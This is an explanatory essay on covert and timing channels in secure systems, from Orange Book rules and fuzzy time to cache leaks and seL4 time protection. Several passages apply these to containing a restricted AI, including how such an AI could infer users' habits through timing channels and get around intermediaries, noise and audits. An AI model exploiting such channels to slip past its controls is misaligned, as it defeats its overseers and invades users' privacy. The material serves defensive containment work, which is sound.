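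The criterion does not cover long leaks, so Moskowitz and Kang wanted sites to use it together with capacity. A site could also tighten it for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang gave the form of the limit but did not recommend any values, so somebody still has to decide how many bits would do harm. They also left the practical trade-offs with performance for later work. The criterion's first two quantities set a total allowance over a fixed period, which suits a restricted AI better than a rate because a damaging fact about a user may take only a few bits to convey.

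### What later standards kept

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, eventually replaced the Orange Book. Its early versions had a separate requirement for covert channel analysis. The Common Criteria (1999) defined three levels of rigour for the search: informal, systematic and exhaustive. At every level, the developer had to estimate each channel's worst-case capacity and describe the most damaging way to exploit it. Evaluators then checked the analysis and tested parts of it. The requirement applied only to products with a policy on information flow and set no maximum rate.

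Covert channel analysis seems to have lost its separate place to a general vulnerability analysis in the 2006 revision. Some related provisions survive. Under the Common Criteria (2022), whoever writes a product's security requirements can include a promise to limit illicit flows, to eliminate some or all of them, or to monitor those above a certain capacity. The standard leaves any maximum capacity blank for the writer to fill in. These promises depend on only one other requirement, that the product have a flow policy. The writer can therefore promise a limit without including a separate requirement to search for the channels, though an evaluator may still look for them.

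American federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control SC-31 covers covert channel analysis. Under this control, as CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces it, an organisation identifies potential covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Three optional additions are to test some of the channels to see whether anyone could exploit them, reduce their bandwidth to values the organisation chooses, and measure their bandwidth during normal use of the system.

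NIST groups its controls into baselines, the standard starting sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. SC-31, the control for covert channel analysis, is in none of them, so even an agency with a high-impact system has to choose to add it. NIST considers the analysis useful mainly where information could cross between security domains, for example on a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks.

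Both standards followed the Center's advice to let each site choose its own limit. But when the Center gave that advice, every developer who wanted a class B2 rating or higher first had to search for channels and estimate their rates. In the newer standards, the search is mostly optional too. An organisation that never adopts SC-31 doesn't have to choose a limit or find out whether it needs one.

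### A rate limit for a large secret

Rate limits are still used where the secret is very large. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described new protections for its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The more than 100 security controls included new limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

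The limit works because the weights are so large. Anthropic did not publish its figures, but suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 million bits per second. A thief who tries to go faster creates unusually heavy traffic, which security systems can detect and block. The Center made a similar argument about satellite images, but the argument is stronger here because a small fraction of a model's weights is probably of little use.

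Anthropic called the control "preliminary" and expected its limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. A longer Anthropic report described it as experimental, and as a step towards possibly keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to work out how data flows out of its internal systems, much the same benefit the Orange Book's search was supposed to bring. The security standard behind these measures did not aim to stop the most capable state-backed attackers, who might have the patience for a slow theft.

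The same limit would not protect a short secret. At 1 million bits per second, the Center's 64-bit key would leak in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the traffic would look normal.

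## Removing, slowing and adding noise to channels

The developer must deal with any channel that exceeds the limit for its site. The National Computer Security Center advised removing the channel if possible, slowing it or adding noise if not, and auditing whatever remained. Each remedy has a drawback, usually slower performance or wasted hardware.

### Giving each level its own share

A sender and receiver can't use a channel if they no longer share the resource behind it, and sometimes the sharing is easy to end. A program can signal through the processor time that appears on a bill. The Center suggested keeping separate accounts for each security level, or replacing the bills with fixed limits on use, and thought neither would cause much trouble. UNIX programs also share a set of names for objects such as message queues, but developers can give each level its own set without slowing the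 system significantly.

Memory is harder to divide. If each security level has a fixed portion, no program can signal by using up another level's memory, but one level's memory may go unused while programs at another level run short.

Developers can't divide the bus, the path between processors and memory, in the same way, but the levels can take turns using it. The Center described a scheduler that lets programs run at the same time only if they have the same level. If the waiting programs on a four-processor machine all have different levels, three processors do nothing. The Center therefore wanted administrators to be able to turn this mode on and off.

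Proctor and Neumann compared four ways to allocate a resource among levels. The table applies them to processor time.

| Strategy | Who gets the processor | Covert channel? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Each level, in fixed time slots | No | Slots go unused while other levels wait |
| Dynamic | Whichever level has work to do | Yes | Low programs can tell when high ones are busy |
| Delayed | The lowest level with work to do; higher levels borrow what is left | No | Extra waiting, and a busy low level can shut out the others |
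| Manual | Each level, in shares based on operators' choices or on who is logged in | No | Shares match the real demand only roughly |

Delayed allocation works because a low program can always take back a resource that a high program has borrowed. If an Unclassified program needs the processor while a Secret program is using it, the Unclassified program gets it at the start of the next time slice. The Unclassified program must wait until then even if the processor is idle, because immediate service would show that no Secret program was running.

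Manual allocation can be partly automated. For instance, the system could give each level a share of processor time in proportion to the number of people logged in at that level. A Trojan horse can't change the shares, because people log in through a protected connection that no untrusted program can imitate. If the number of people at high levels is secret, each level's share must depend only on the logins at or below that level.

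Even with these strategies, Proctor and Neumann doubted that anyone could remove every channel from a general-purpose processor that served several levels. They proposed giving each level its own processors and ordinary disks. A few specially built disk drives would hold copies of files for higher levels to read. To prevent the disk-arm channel, each drive would follow a schedule of time periods and return its arm to a set position at the end of each, so one period's requests could not affect the next.

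A system with hundreds of levels would not necessarily need hundreds of processors. Two levels can share a processor if every user is cleared for both or for neither, because nobody gains anything from a leak between them.

In this design, the copies would lag behind the originals, and people would have to do part of any downgrade by hand. Proctor and Neumann thought falling hardware prices would make the extra processors affordable. Millen suggested, not entirely seriously, that nobody built the system because sponsors did not want to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

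### Delays before error messages

A developer who can't remove a channel can slow it by adding a delay. The delay usually disrupts ordinary programs least if it comes just before an error message that reports a full table or disk, because they rarely run into these errors, while a spy program that signals by filling the table runs into them constantly.

The inode-table channel shows how long such a delay has to be. Its receiver learns that the table is full when it fails to open a file. Suppose the developer adds two seconds to every failure. The informal formula, which assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common, then gives a rate of just under 1 bit per second, down from 47.3. But a 1 now takes about a hundred times as long to send as a 0, so the sender does better by sending mostly 0s. With the delay added, Millen's equation becomes

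(1 − x^−2018)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−2048.4,

which gives a capacity of about 2.5 bits per second. To get it down to 1 bit per second, the developer has to make each failure last about 6.3 seconds longer. At that point the sender's best code uses a 1 only about once in 80 signals. A developer who used only the informal formula would choose a delay less than a third as long as necessary.

Putting the delay in the right part of the code can be difficult. Five UNIX calls, including those that create, open and delete files, can reach the same flag in a file's internal record. The developer can delay each call separately, using the shortest delay that works for it. This takes more code, and the code for a call may not show which channel is in use. For example, the call that creates a file can return the same error code for two different full tables, so the developer can't give each table its own minimum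 delay there.

The alternative is to put one delay in a low-level routine that all these calls use. That delay has to be long enough to limit the fastest channel that passes through the routine, so calls that could only leak slowly wait just as long.

Some developers slowed covert channels by slowing the whole system. Millen describes a system with an adjustable setting that added a given number of milliseconds to every system call, and he called it one of the simplest solutions he had seen. An administrator could make the leak as slow as they liked, but the delay also slowed every legitimate program.

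### Random numbers and decoys

Delays don't suit channels that work through ordinary, successful operations. In one such channel, a sender creates processes and a receiver works out how many from the ID numbers the system assigns. The Center estimated that this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Delaying process creation would slow everyone who starts a program. Giving each new process a random unused number is better, because it adds almost no overhead and can make the leak negligible. If there are too few numbers to choose from, the developer may still have to delay the calls that read them.

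For other channels, the system can run decoy processes between the sender's and the receiver's turns on the processor to change the shared variable at random. The Center cited an analysis in which decoys cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%. A cut of that size would still leave the inode-table channel with about 12 bits per second, and the decoys take processor time from other processes.

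### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation tried a broader remedy in its VAX security kernel, which ran several operating systems on one computer and kept them apart. The company designed the kernel for an A1 rating, but the hardware had fast timing channels. Digital responded with fuzzy time, which Hu (1992), a Digital engineer, describes as a set of techniques for adding noise to every clock that a process can use.

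Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes one of the fast channels, in which programs on different processors communicate through a shared bus. Each millisecond, a Trojan horse on one processor sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. A program on another processor constantly makes its own requests and counts how many finish, reading a low count as a 1 and a normal count as a 0. The channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second, at least ten times the rate that the Orange Book classified as high.

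The receiver needs a clock to know when each millisecond ends. Even without the computer's official clock, a program can keep time by noting when a disk finishes a task or data arrives from another device. Digital's kernel therefore held back all such events and delivered them at the next tick of a fuzzy clock, which ticked at random intervals of 1 to 19 milliseconds. The ticks that delivered incoming events were 20 milliseconds apart on average, presumably because they alternated with ticks for outgoing ones. Programs could read the time of day only to the nearest tenth of a second.

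With the fuzzy clock, the receiver could take only about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the Trojan horse could not tell when the receiver's next interval would begin. The Trojan horse could put more information into each reading by varying the amount of bus traffic, but sixteen distinguishable amounts would give only 4 bits per reading, and Hu found that the randomness made most such schemes impractical.

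Fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of the processor's capacity in tests with several programs running. Gray pointed out that these tests did not measure response time. A disk request waits for one tick on its way out and another on its way back, which could slow a database noticeably. Programs that control machinery in real time may need a more accurate clock than fuzzy time allows. Fuzzy time also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second. To produce them fast enough, Digital's designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator, although a spy who could predict the ticks would undo much of the protection.

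### How much still leaked

Digital reported that fuzzy time cut the bus-contention channel to less than 10 bits per second. Hu and his colleague John Wray told Gray that the team got this figure by writing a sender and a receiver and timing them on the real system. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, because a more skilled spy might send more than the testers did.

Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, assuming the same 20-millisecond average. That is about one bit for each tick that delivers incoming events, and far above the Orange Book's guideline of 1 bit per second. Trostle's channel may not be the one Digital measured, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. He suggested several countermeasures that would close or reduce the channels he found, including a redesigned scheduler.

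Gray tried to calculate the capacity of the bus-contention channel and concluded, as Hu had, that the problem was intractable. A Trojan horse that makes one choice per millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in a tenth of a second, and calculating the capacity requires finding the best way to choose among patterns of unlimited length.

The calculated capacity of the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time depends on what the analyst assumes about the environment in which the spy uses it. *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (Gray, 1993) partly gets round this. Gray showed how to calculate the capacity under the weakest of the assumptions he considered, and argued that the result is an upper bound under the stronger ones too. An analyst can therefore give a limit that no spy can exceed under any of these assumptions, but it may be well above what a spy could achieve in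 practice.

Gray also proposed a remedy that is easier to analyse. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware chooses at random between two modes. In the secure mode, each processor can use the bus only in its own time slot, so nothing leaks. In the other mode, they compete for it as usual. Gray assumed that a spy could distinguish 100 amounts of traffic, which gives a capacity of just under 700 bits per second if the bus never enters the secure mode. The capacity falls almost in proportion to the time spent in the secure mode.

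This makes the tradeoff easy to calculate. Slowing the channel to 10 bits per second requires keeping the bus in secure mode about 98.5% of the time. On a machine with four processors, a processor that could otherwise have used the whole bus would then get only about 26% of it. Removing the channel completely would still leave that processor 25%, so the developer might as well do that. The method also needs special hardware and works only on this one channel, whereas fuzzy time slows signalling through every channel in the system.

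Digital cancelled the kernel, and *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) discusses why, and what later designers can learn from it. Researchers returned to fuzzy time when cloud companies began running different customers' programs on the same machines. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) considers it for Xen, which runs several operating systems on one computer. The processors Xen usually runs on have a counter that programs can use as a very precise clock, so it was unclear whether fuzzy time would still work.

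Wu and Ford (2015) made time deterministic instead of random. Their prototype gives each customer's software a clock that does not reveal real delays inside the cloud, and paces the software's output to limit what an outside observer can learn.

### When a coarser clock leaks more

Web browsers use a simpler version of the remedy, in which the clock stays regular but ticks less often. Browser makers adopted it after researchers showed that a malicious website could learn about its visitors by timing operations in their browsers. *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, shows that a less precise clock does not always reveal less.

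Their counterexample has two possible secrets. The program finishes at time 2 for one and at time 3 for the other. A clock that advances every 2 units reads 2 in both cases, so the observer learns nothing. A coarser clock that advances every 3 units ticks at time 3, so it reads 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, which reveals the secret.

Vasilikos and colleagues also proved that if a system behaves deterministically, a coarser clock never leaks more than the old one when its interval is a multiple of the old interval. For example, going from 2 units to 4 never increases the leak, but going from 2 to 3 can.

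An observer can also use a coarse clock to make a fine one. Suppose the clock ticks every 10 milliseconds and the observer has a small loop that takes 1 millisecond. The observer starts the operation it wants to time at a tick, and when the operation finishes, it repeats the loop until the next tick. If the loop runs seven times, the operation took about 3 milliseconds.

Even a loop that lasts longer than the interval between ticks can work. In another of their examples, the clock again ticks every 10 units and the observer wants to tell an operation of 8 units from one of 9. After nine loops of 19 units each, the total time, including the operation, is 179 or 180 units, so the clock reads 170 or 180. Both tricks rely on regular ticks. Digital's random ticks would spoil a single measurement of this kind, although an observer who could repeat it might still average out the noise.

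### The Pump

Some channels carry information that honest users need. In the payroll example, the acknowledgement that a low-level program relies on is also a timing channel. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposes a device for this problem.

The Pump sits between a low program, Low, and a high one, High. When Low sends a message, the Pump stores it in a buffer with room for n messages and sends Low an acknowledgement. It then passes the message to High, keeping its copy until High acknowledges receipt. Low therefore receives nothing directly from High.

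High can still affect the timing by refusing messages until the buffer is full. Low's next acknowledgement must then wait until High accepts a message and frees a space. If High can choose between a delay of τ and one of 2τ, it can send about 0.694/τ bits per unit of time, for the same reason as in the Fibonacci example. With many possible delays, the rate approaches 1/τ.

To prevent this, the Pump adds a random delay. The time Low waits for an acknowledgement is

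L = O + S + A,

where O is the fixed time for handling a message, S is any wait for space in the buffer, and A is the random delay. The Pump keeps a running average H of High's last m response times and sets the average of A so that L is also about H on average. If Low got its answers faster than that, the buffer would fill up and High could signal through it. If Low got them more slowly, High would sit waiting for messages.

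The random delay must have no upper limit. If it never exceeded, say, 10 milliseconds, High could hold up an acknowledgement for longer than that, and Low would know that the extra delay was deliberate. Kang and Moskowitz used an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but always possible. In practice, the Pump would need a cut-off so that Low did not wait forever, but they noted that it could be very long.

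To send a clear signal, High has to change the running average, which takes about m messages. Kang and Moskowitz made m at least as large as n and estimated that the capacity falls from at most 1/O to at most 1/(nO). If the time to handle a message (O) is 1 millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages (n), the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. They considered three strategies that High might use and judged that combining them would not do much better. Their estimate is well argued, but it does not prove that the limit holds for every strategy.

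The Pump has almost no effect on throughput when there is no Trojan horse, because Low can send messages about as fast as High accepts them. The simplest alternative, limiting acknowledgements to the Orange Book's rates, might allow only one message per second. A larger buffer cuts the leak further but requires a longer running average, so the Pump will probably adapt more slowly when High's real speed changes. The Pump can reduce the leak still more by doubling its average delay when the buffer is 80% full and tripling it at 90%, but honest users then wait longer whenever High falls behind.

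A restricted AI would be in Low's position when it sends proofs to people. If it received an acknowledgement when someone opened a proof, it could learn about that person's working hours. An intermediary program could instead store each proof and acknowledge it immediately. A theorem prover's output is small enough that the storage need never fill up, so the readers' behaviour would not affect the acknowledgements. This would remove the channel without random delays, but the queries people send would still carry information to the AI.

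### Removal or reduction

If a developer really has removed a channel, no spy can use it. Adding noise, by contrast, gives less protection the more signals the receiver can collect. In Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel, a spy can repeat an answer until the errors cancel out.

The wait is easy to estimate. Suppose each signal is right with probability ½ + ε, and the errors are independent. The number of repetitions the receiver needs to be 99% sure of the answer is roughly

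n ≈ 1.35 / ε²

when ε is small. Halving the receiver's advantage therefore makes the wait four times as long. If 45% of the signals are wrong, ε is 0.05 and the receiver needs about 540 of them. This much noise cuts a channel's capacity by more than 99%. But a channel with 1,000 signals per second, like the bus-contention channel, would still deliver the answer in about half a second.

The same noise delays an AI's learning for much longer on a slow channel. In the earlier example, an AI sees one request a day and could work out whether a mathematician is an early riser. Each arrival time points to the right answer 75% of the time, so an AI that starts with even odds needs 19 days to be 99% sure. Suppose an intermediary program moves a random 40% of the requests to the other half of the available time slots, holding some until the next day. The AI's chance of being right from a single request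 then falls to 55%, and it needs about 540 days.

The noise may delay the answer long enough if the mathematician uses the AI for only a few months. If she uses it for years, or if the AI can combine her requests with other clues about her habits, it can still work out the answer eventually. An intermediary that delivered every request at a fixed time would leave the AI no timing variations to average, but she would have to wait for her proofs.

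## Auditing use and re-testing after approval

Some channels stay open because the developer can't remove them or slow them enough. The Orange Book addressed these through auditing, in which the system records events that could be part of a covert transmission and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The National Computer Security Center described this as a deterrent because the channel still works, but a spy who expects the auditor to notice may not use it.

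This deters a spy only if detection is close to certain, and the Orange Book did not require that. It required systems to be able to audit covert channels but did not require anyone to switch the auditing on. The Center admitted that this limited the deterrent. The requirement also covered only storage channels, even at the classes where developers had to search for timing channels too.

### What a record has to show

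A usable record identifies the variable that carried the signal, the process that changed it and the process that read it. With all three, an auditor can tell who was communicating and estimate how fast. The Center added that users must not be able to bypass the recording, and that false alarms must be rare enough for the auditor to tell a leak from harmless activity.

The audit records of the time fell short of this because they had no field for the internal variable. They listed the process, the file or other object, the security levels, the operation and whether it succeeded. In the inode-table channel, for example, the sender and the receiver both work by opening files. A record of a successful open could therefore come from the sender signalling a 1, the receiver reading a 0, or an analyst's text editor. A failure is more informative, because an error message about a full table shows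 that the caller has learned the table's state.

Shieh and Gligor studied this ambiguity in Secure Xenix in 1990. It arises partly because the same operation can have different effects depending on the state of the system. Shieh later gave the example of the call that creates a file. If no file of that name exists, the call reduces the number of further files the disk can hold. If one does exist, the call empties it, which frees disk space. The two cases affect different channels, but an ordinary log would record only that the call succeeded. A single operation can also involve the variables of several channels at once, so the auditor may not know which channel the processes were using, if any.

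To fix this, they proposed adding fields to the audit record for the variables themselves, and the Center recommended that developers include the variables wherever possible. The recording code has to cover every route through the trusted computing base to a variable, or some uses will go unrecorded. Many operations can reach each variable, so this is a lot of code to add and check.

### Telling a message from ordinary work

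Even with better records, an auditor generally can't find out what has leaked, because a Trojan horse can encrypt a secret before sending it. The auditor also can't reliably tell a message from random activity. The Center thought only an unbroken run of 0s or of 1s could safely count as noise.

Shieh proposed a statistical test to reduce the false alarms. Suppose the log contains n signals over T seconds, and k of them are 0s. The test estimates the probability that the next signal is a 0 as

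p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

It then calculates how unpredictable each signal is, in bits, and multiplies by the number of signals per second:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

B = nH / T.

The system reports the sequence to the auditor if B is above 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. Otherwise it treats the sequence as noise. For example, if 100 signals arrive in ten minutes and half of them are 0s, B is about 0.17 bits per second and the system reports the sequence. If 99 of them are 0s, B is about 0.02 and the system doesn't report it.

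However, the test ignores the order of the signals. Two honest programs that take turns filling and freeing the same table could produce a repeating 0, 1, 0, 1, which conveys nothing. The formula would give this pattern the same score as an encrypted message with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The test can therefore discard some harmless activity, but a high score doesn't establish that anyone is sending a message.

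False alarms matter more if real leaks are rare. Suppose 1,000 people each log in once on each of 250 working days, and the audit wrongly flags one session in a thousand. The auditor then has 250 innocent sessions to investigate every year. If a Trojan horse transmits in a single session and the audit catches it, the auditor has to find that session among 251 flagged ones without being able to read any of the messages.

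Auditing is impractical for some timing channels. In the bus-contention channel, for example, the processor carries out the sender's memory reads without involving the operating system, so the system has no event to log. Developers have to remove such a channel, slow it, or accept it without monitoring.

Auditing a restricted AI would be easier in one respect, because an intermediary program can log a copy of everything it delivers, along with the time. The receiver is known, and the program can count the bits against a total allowance as they arrive. But auditing can't deter a mathematician from giving something away by accident. By the time an auditor finds a page about somebody's colleague in the log, the AI has already read it. The developers could go back to a saved copy of the AI from before the mistake, as long as the AI had not stored the information anywhere else. They would also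 have to keep the log away from the AI, since it would be a detailed record of the users.

### Little public evidence of real use

Millen reported that Bob Morris confirmed, in one word, that somebody had tried to exploit a covert channel. Such public testimony is still unusual. Millen attributed the long silence to the subject's sensitivity. Organisations have good reasons to withhold details of any spy they catch this way, and they cannot report cases they fail to detect.

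Researchers have therefore relied on demonstrations. In *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, DeJong (1995) examined Trusted Solaris 1.1, a Sun Microsystems product in class B1. The Orange Book did not require a search for covert channels in that class. DeJong identified storage channels, wrote programs that exploited them, and collected the audit trails to see whether an administrator could detect the transmissions.

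In such an experiment, unlike in a study of a working system's logs, the experimenter knows that a leak took place. If a site's logs show no covert transmissions, there may have been none, or the audit may have missed them. An accreditor could estimate how many transmissions an audit misses by having someone send harmless test messages without warning the auditors. A clean log would be more reassuring at a site where the auditors had found most of the test messages.

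### Figures that expire

The Orange Book called for assurance throughout a system's life, but a bandwidth figure describes one machine at one time. The figure depends on the speed of the processor and disk, the amount of memory, and the presence and size of any caches. The Center asked developers to document how much their results would change with the configuration, so that an accreditor could judge a machine that differed from the one the developers had tested.

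A faster machine can increase a covert channel's capacity even if the operating system is unchanged. If every operation took a tenth of the time, the capacity of the inode-table channel would rise from 47.6 bits per second to 476, well past the Orange Book's "high" rate of 100.

If the developer has already slowed a channel with a delay, the effect of moving to a faster machine depends on how the delay is timed. In the earlier example, a delay of about 6.3 seconds before each error message reduced this channel to 1 bit per second. If the system times the delay by the clock, the channel carries only about 1.4 bits per second on the faster machine, according to Millen's equation, because the delay still takes up most of the time. But if the programmers created the delay by making the processor count through a loop, the faster machine finishes the loop in 0.63 seconds and the channel carries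 10 bits per second. The Center advised making delays adjustable partly because the same operating system may need different settings on different hardware.

It also let developers estimate a channel's original bandwidth from engineering data, but required them to measure the bandwidth after adding a delay or other restriction, to find out whether the restriction worked. This measurement depends on the hardware as much as the original estimate does.

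### Processor caches

Hardware can also introduce channels that no earlier analysis covered. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Programs that take turns on the processor share the cache, and each pushes out some of the others' data. A high program can send a 1 by pushing out a low program's data, or a 0 by leaving it alone. The low program then times its own reads and interprets slow ones as a 1, because its data is no longer in the cache.

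Hu and Mason, two engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, described this channel in a patent application from about 1990, *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*. They noted that a system could close the channel by clearing the cache whenever it switched programs, but that this would significantly slow a modern computer. Their scheduler clears it less often. It runs programs in order of rising classification as far as possible, and clears the cache only before switching to a program that is not allowed to read the previous one's data. For example, if two Unclassified and two Secret programs take turns, the system has to clear the cache twice in each round if the levels alternate, but only once if it runs both Unclassified programs first.

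Evaluators paid less attention to the processor than to the software running on it. *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995) discusses this imbalance and analyses a family of chips in detail. The analysis found both design features that could have unexpected and undesirable results in a secure system and reported errors that made some versions of the chips unsuitable for such a system.

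Later researchers used caches as side channels, which need no cooperating sender. *Time Protection* cites 2015 attacks that extracted encryption keys from a program running on a different core (one of the several processors on a modern chip). People traditionally considered covert channels a smaller threat than side channels, because a covert channel needs a cooperating sender inside the system.

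The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, weakened that argument. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. A Spectre attacker provokes wrong predictions in an innocent program, so that the instructions run early handle a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache. The attacker then reads the trace by timing memory accesses. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains that the attacker in effect builds a Trojan horse from pieces of a program that contains none.

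Spectre undermines the exception that Proctor and Neumann allowed for sites where qualified people check every program for Trojan horses, because a program can pass that check and still leak. A site that had accepted a cache channel on these grounds needed to reconsider in 2018, even if its hardware, software and users had not changed.

### Six chips and 2,000 hours

In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured how well two defences worked on successive generations of hardware. They ran the seL4 kernel, whose proofs don't cover timing, on six chips released between 2005 and 2012 and collected about 2,000 hours of observations over a year.

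In the main experiment, a sender and a receiver took turns on one core. The sender overwrote a chosen number of cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache stores data. The receiver then counted how many lines it could access in a fixed time, which was fewer when the sender had pushed out more of the receiver's data. The team repeated this for every possible number of overwritten lines to build a table of how likely each count was for each number. They calculated the channel's capacity from this table, which had about 1.5 billion entries for one Samsung chip, the Exynos4412. On that chip, each observation carried about 7 bits, and the receiver made 333 observations per second.

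One of the defences, instruction-based scheduling, switches programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. The receiver then reads the same number of lines in each turn, however slow the reads are. This defence works only if the receiver has no other clock. The other defence, cache colouring, gives each program memory that maps to its own part of the main cache, so programs can't push out each other's data. The smaller caches inside the core can't be divided this way, so the kernel empties them between turns.

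| Chip | Released | No defence (bits/s) | Instruction-based scheduling (bits/s) | Cache colouring (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | no figure | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

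Without a defence, every chip leaked at least fourteen times as fast as the Orange Book's "high" rate. At 2,400 bits per second, a page of 2,000 characters would leak in about seven seconds. The defences worked well on the simpler chips and worse on the complex ones. Complexity seems to matter more than age, since the defences worked worse on the 2007 Intel chip than on the simpler Texas Instruments chips released three or four years later.

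Instruction-based scheduling became less effective on newer processors because they don't stop a program exactly when they should. On the Exynos4412, the interrupt that ends a program's turn came late, and the delay depended on how the sender had used the cache. The receiver should have counted exactly 10,000 lines in each turn. It counted about 12 too many when the sender didn't use the cache and about 8 too many when the sender used it moderately, and that difference was enough to carry 400 bits per second.

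Cache colouring became less effective because programs share more than the cache. Some of the remaining leak on the Exynos4412 came from a small table that the processor uses to look up memory addresses. Emptying this table between programs' turns cut the leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find the source of the rest.

They also found a previously unreported channel. ARM processors have a counter that should advance once per clock cycle, but on the AM3358 it apparently missed a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted the next instruction. A sender could influence these predictions and so transmit 1,100 bits per second. In a related test, a receiver that read the counter got 2,900 bits per second from this chip with cache colouring switched on. The table gives only 5 bits per second for the same chip and defence, because the receiver in that test counted cache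 lines. A measured rate therefore applies only to the receiver tested, and a different program might do hundreds of times better.

A measurement can also be too coarse to find a slow channel. With a limited number of observations, chance variation makes even a closed channel appear to leak a little. Cock and colleagues estimated that detecting a leak of 10 bits per second on the Exynos4412 would take about 32,000 observations for each of its 32,768 possible signals, or about 36 days at 3 milliseconds per observation. The chance variation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, so detecting a leak at the Orange Book's 1 bit per second would take about a year, and detecting one at 0.1 would take about ten years. Testing fewer signals would be quicker but might miss the ones that leak. The simplest chip had much less noise, so the team could detect leaks well below 0.1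 bits per second on it.

Software repairs need testing too. The team examined OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers had rewritten part of it to take the same time for every message. An observer on a neighbouring machine could still tell which of two encrypted messages the server was handling 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Distance gave little protection. With the unrepaired version, an observer in Oregon could do about as well against a server in Sydney, some 12,000 kilometres away.

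### Time protection

In 2016, Ge, Yarom and Heiser reported in *Your Processor Leaks Information* that emptying all the hardware caches did not close the cache channels on recent ARM and Intel-type processors. They also found no effective way to clear the part of recent Intel chips that predicts which way a program will branch.

The same research group then proposed that operating systems should provide "time protection", just as they already stop programs from reading each other's memory. *Time Protection* sets out five requirements:

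- The kernel empties everything stored inside a core before a program from another security domain runs there. A domain is a group of programs that may share information.
- Each domain has its own copy of the kernel, because two domains that share the kernel's code can signal through the cache lines it occupies.
- Where domains must still share some kernel data, the kernel uses it in a predictable way.
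- Emptying the caches always takes as long as the slowest possible case. It normally takes longer if a program has changed a lot of data, so the delay itself could carry a signal.
- Devices belonging to one domain can't interrupt another domain's turn.

A version of seL4 with these features ran with little overhead and closed most of the channels the team tested. But the mainstream processors still held some information that no instruction could clear. Another group added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source processor core, which clears all information of this kind and pads the time it takes to do so. The instruction removed all known channels of this type on that core, increased the chip area by 0.4%, and took no longer than emptying the main data cache.

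Once the hardware can clear its own state, it becomes conceivable to prove that timing channels are absent. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that such a proof would be possible for any processor that meets a stated contract with the software. The main obstacle is that nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its reads and writes, so a proof can't follow them one at a time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* instead lists every memory location that a domain might access. If all of them are within the domain's own share, the order doesn't matter.

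By 2023 the team had proved that a system has time protection if it keeps to such lists and its hardware meets the contract. They had not yet connected this result to the existing proofs about seL4, which are over a million lines long. The result also assumed a single core and complete separation between domains, with no messages permitted. A theorem prover that receives queries and returns proofs would need a more flexible policy, which the team left for future work.

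With a proof of this kind, engineers would check whether a new processor meets the contract instead of measuring every channel again. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because the contract covers parts of the chip that manufacturers don't normally document.

None of these results gives a leak rate for the processors and AI accelerators in use in 2026. The measurements on the six chips cover hardware released up to 2012, and the fence.t results cover one open-source core. The developers of a restricted AI would have to measure their own machines or give the AI its own hardware. This precaution matters most if the AI can run programs, for instance to check its proofs. A program could time its own memory reads, and if the intermediary that handles users' original messages ran on the same processor, those timings might reveal something about the messages. Running the AI and the intermediary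 on separate machines, as Proctor and Neumann recommended for multilevel systems, would remove this channel.

### When to test again

A fixed interval, such as once a year, suits this kind of testing badly. A figure can become wrong the day after a test, or stay right for ten years on a machine that nobody touches. It makes more sense to repeat the measurements when something they depend on has changed:

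- **The hardware.** This includes extra memory and updates to the processor's built-in software, as well as a new processor.
- **The operating system or a defence.** A repair to one channel can leave part of it open or create another.
- **Public knowledge.** A newly published attack can make an old figure too low without any change at the site.
- **The site.** New users or more sensitive data can make the old limit too high, even if the channels carry no more than before.

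An occasional test at a fixed date is still useful for catching changes that nobody reported.

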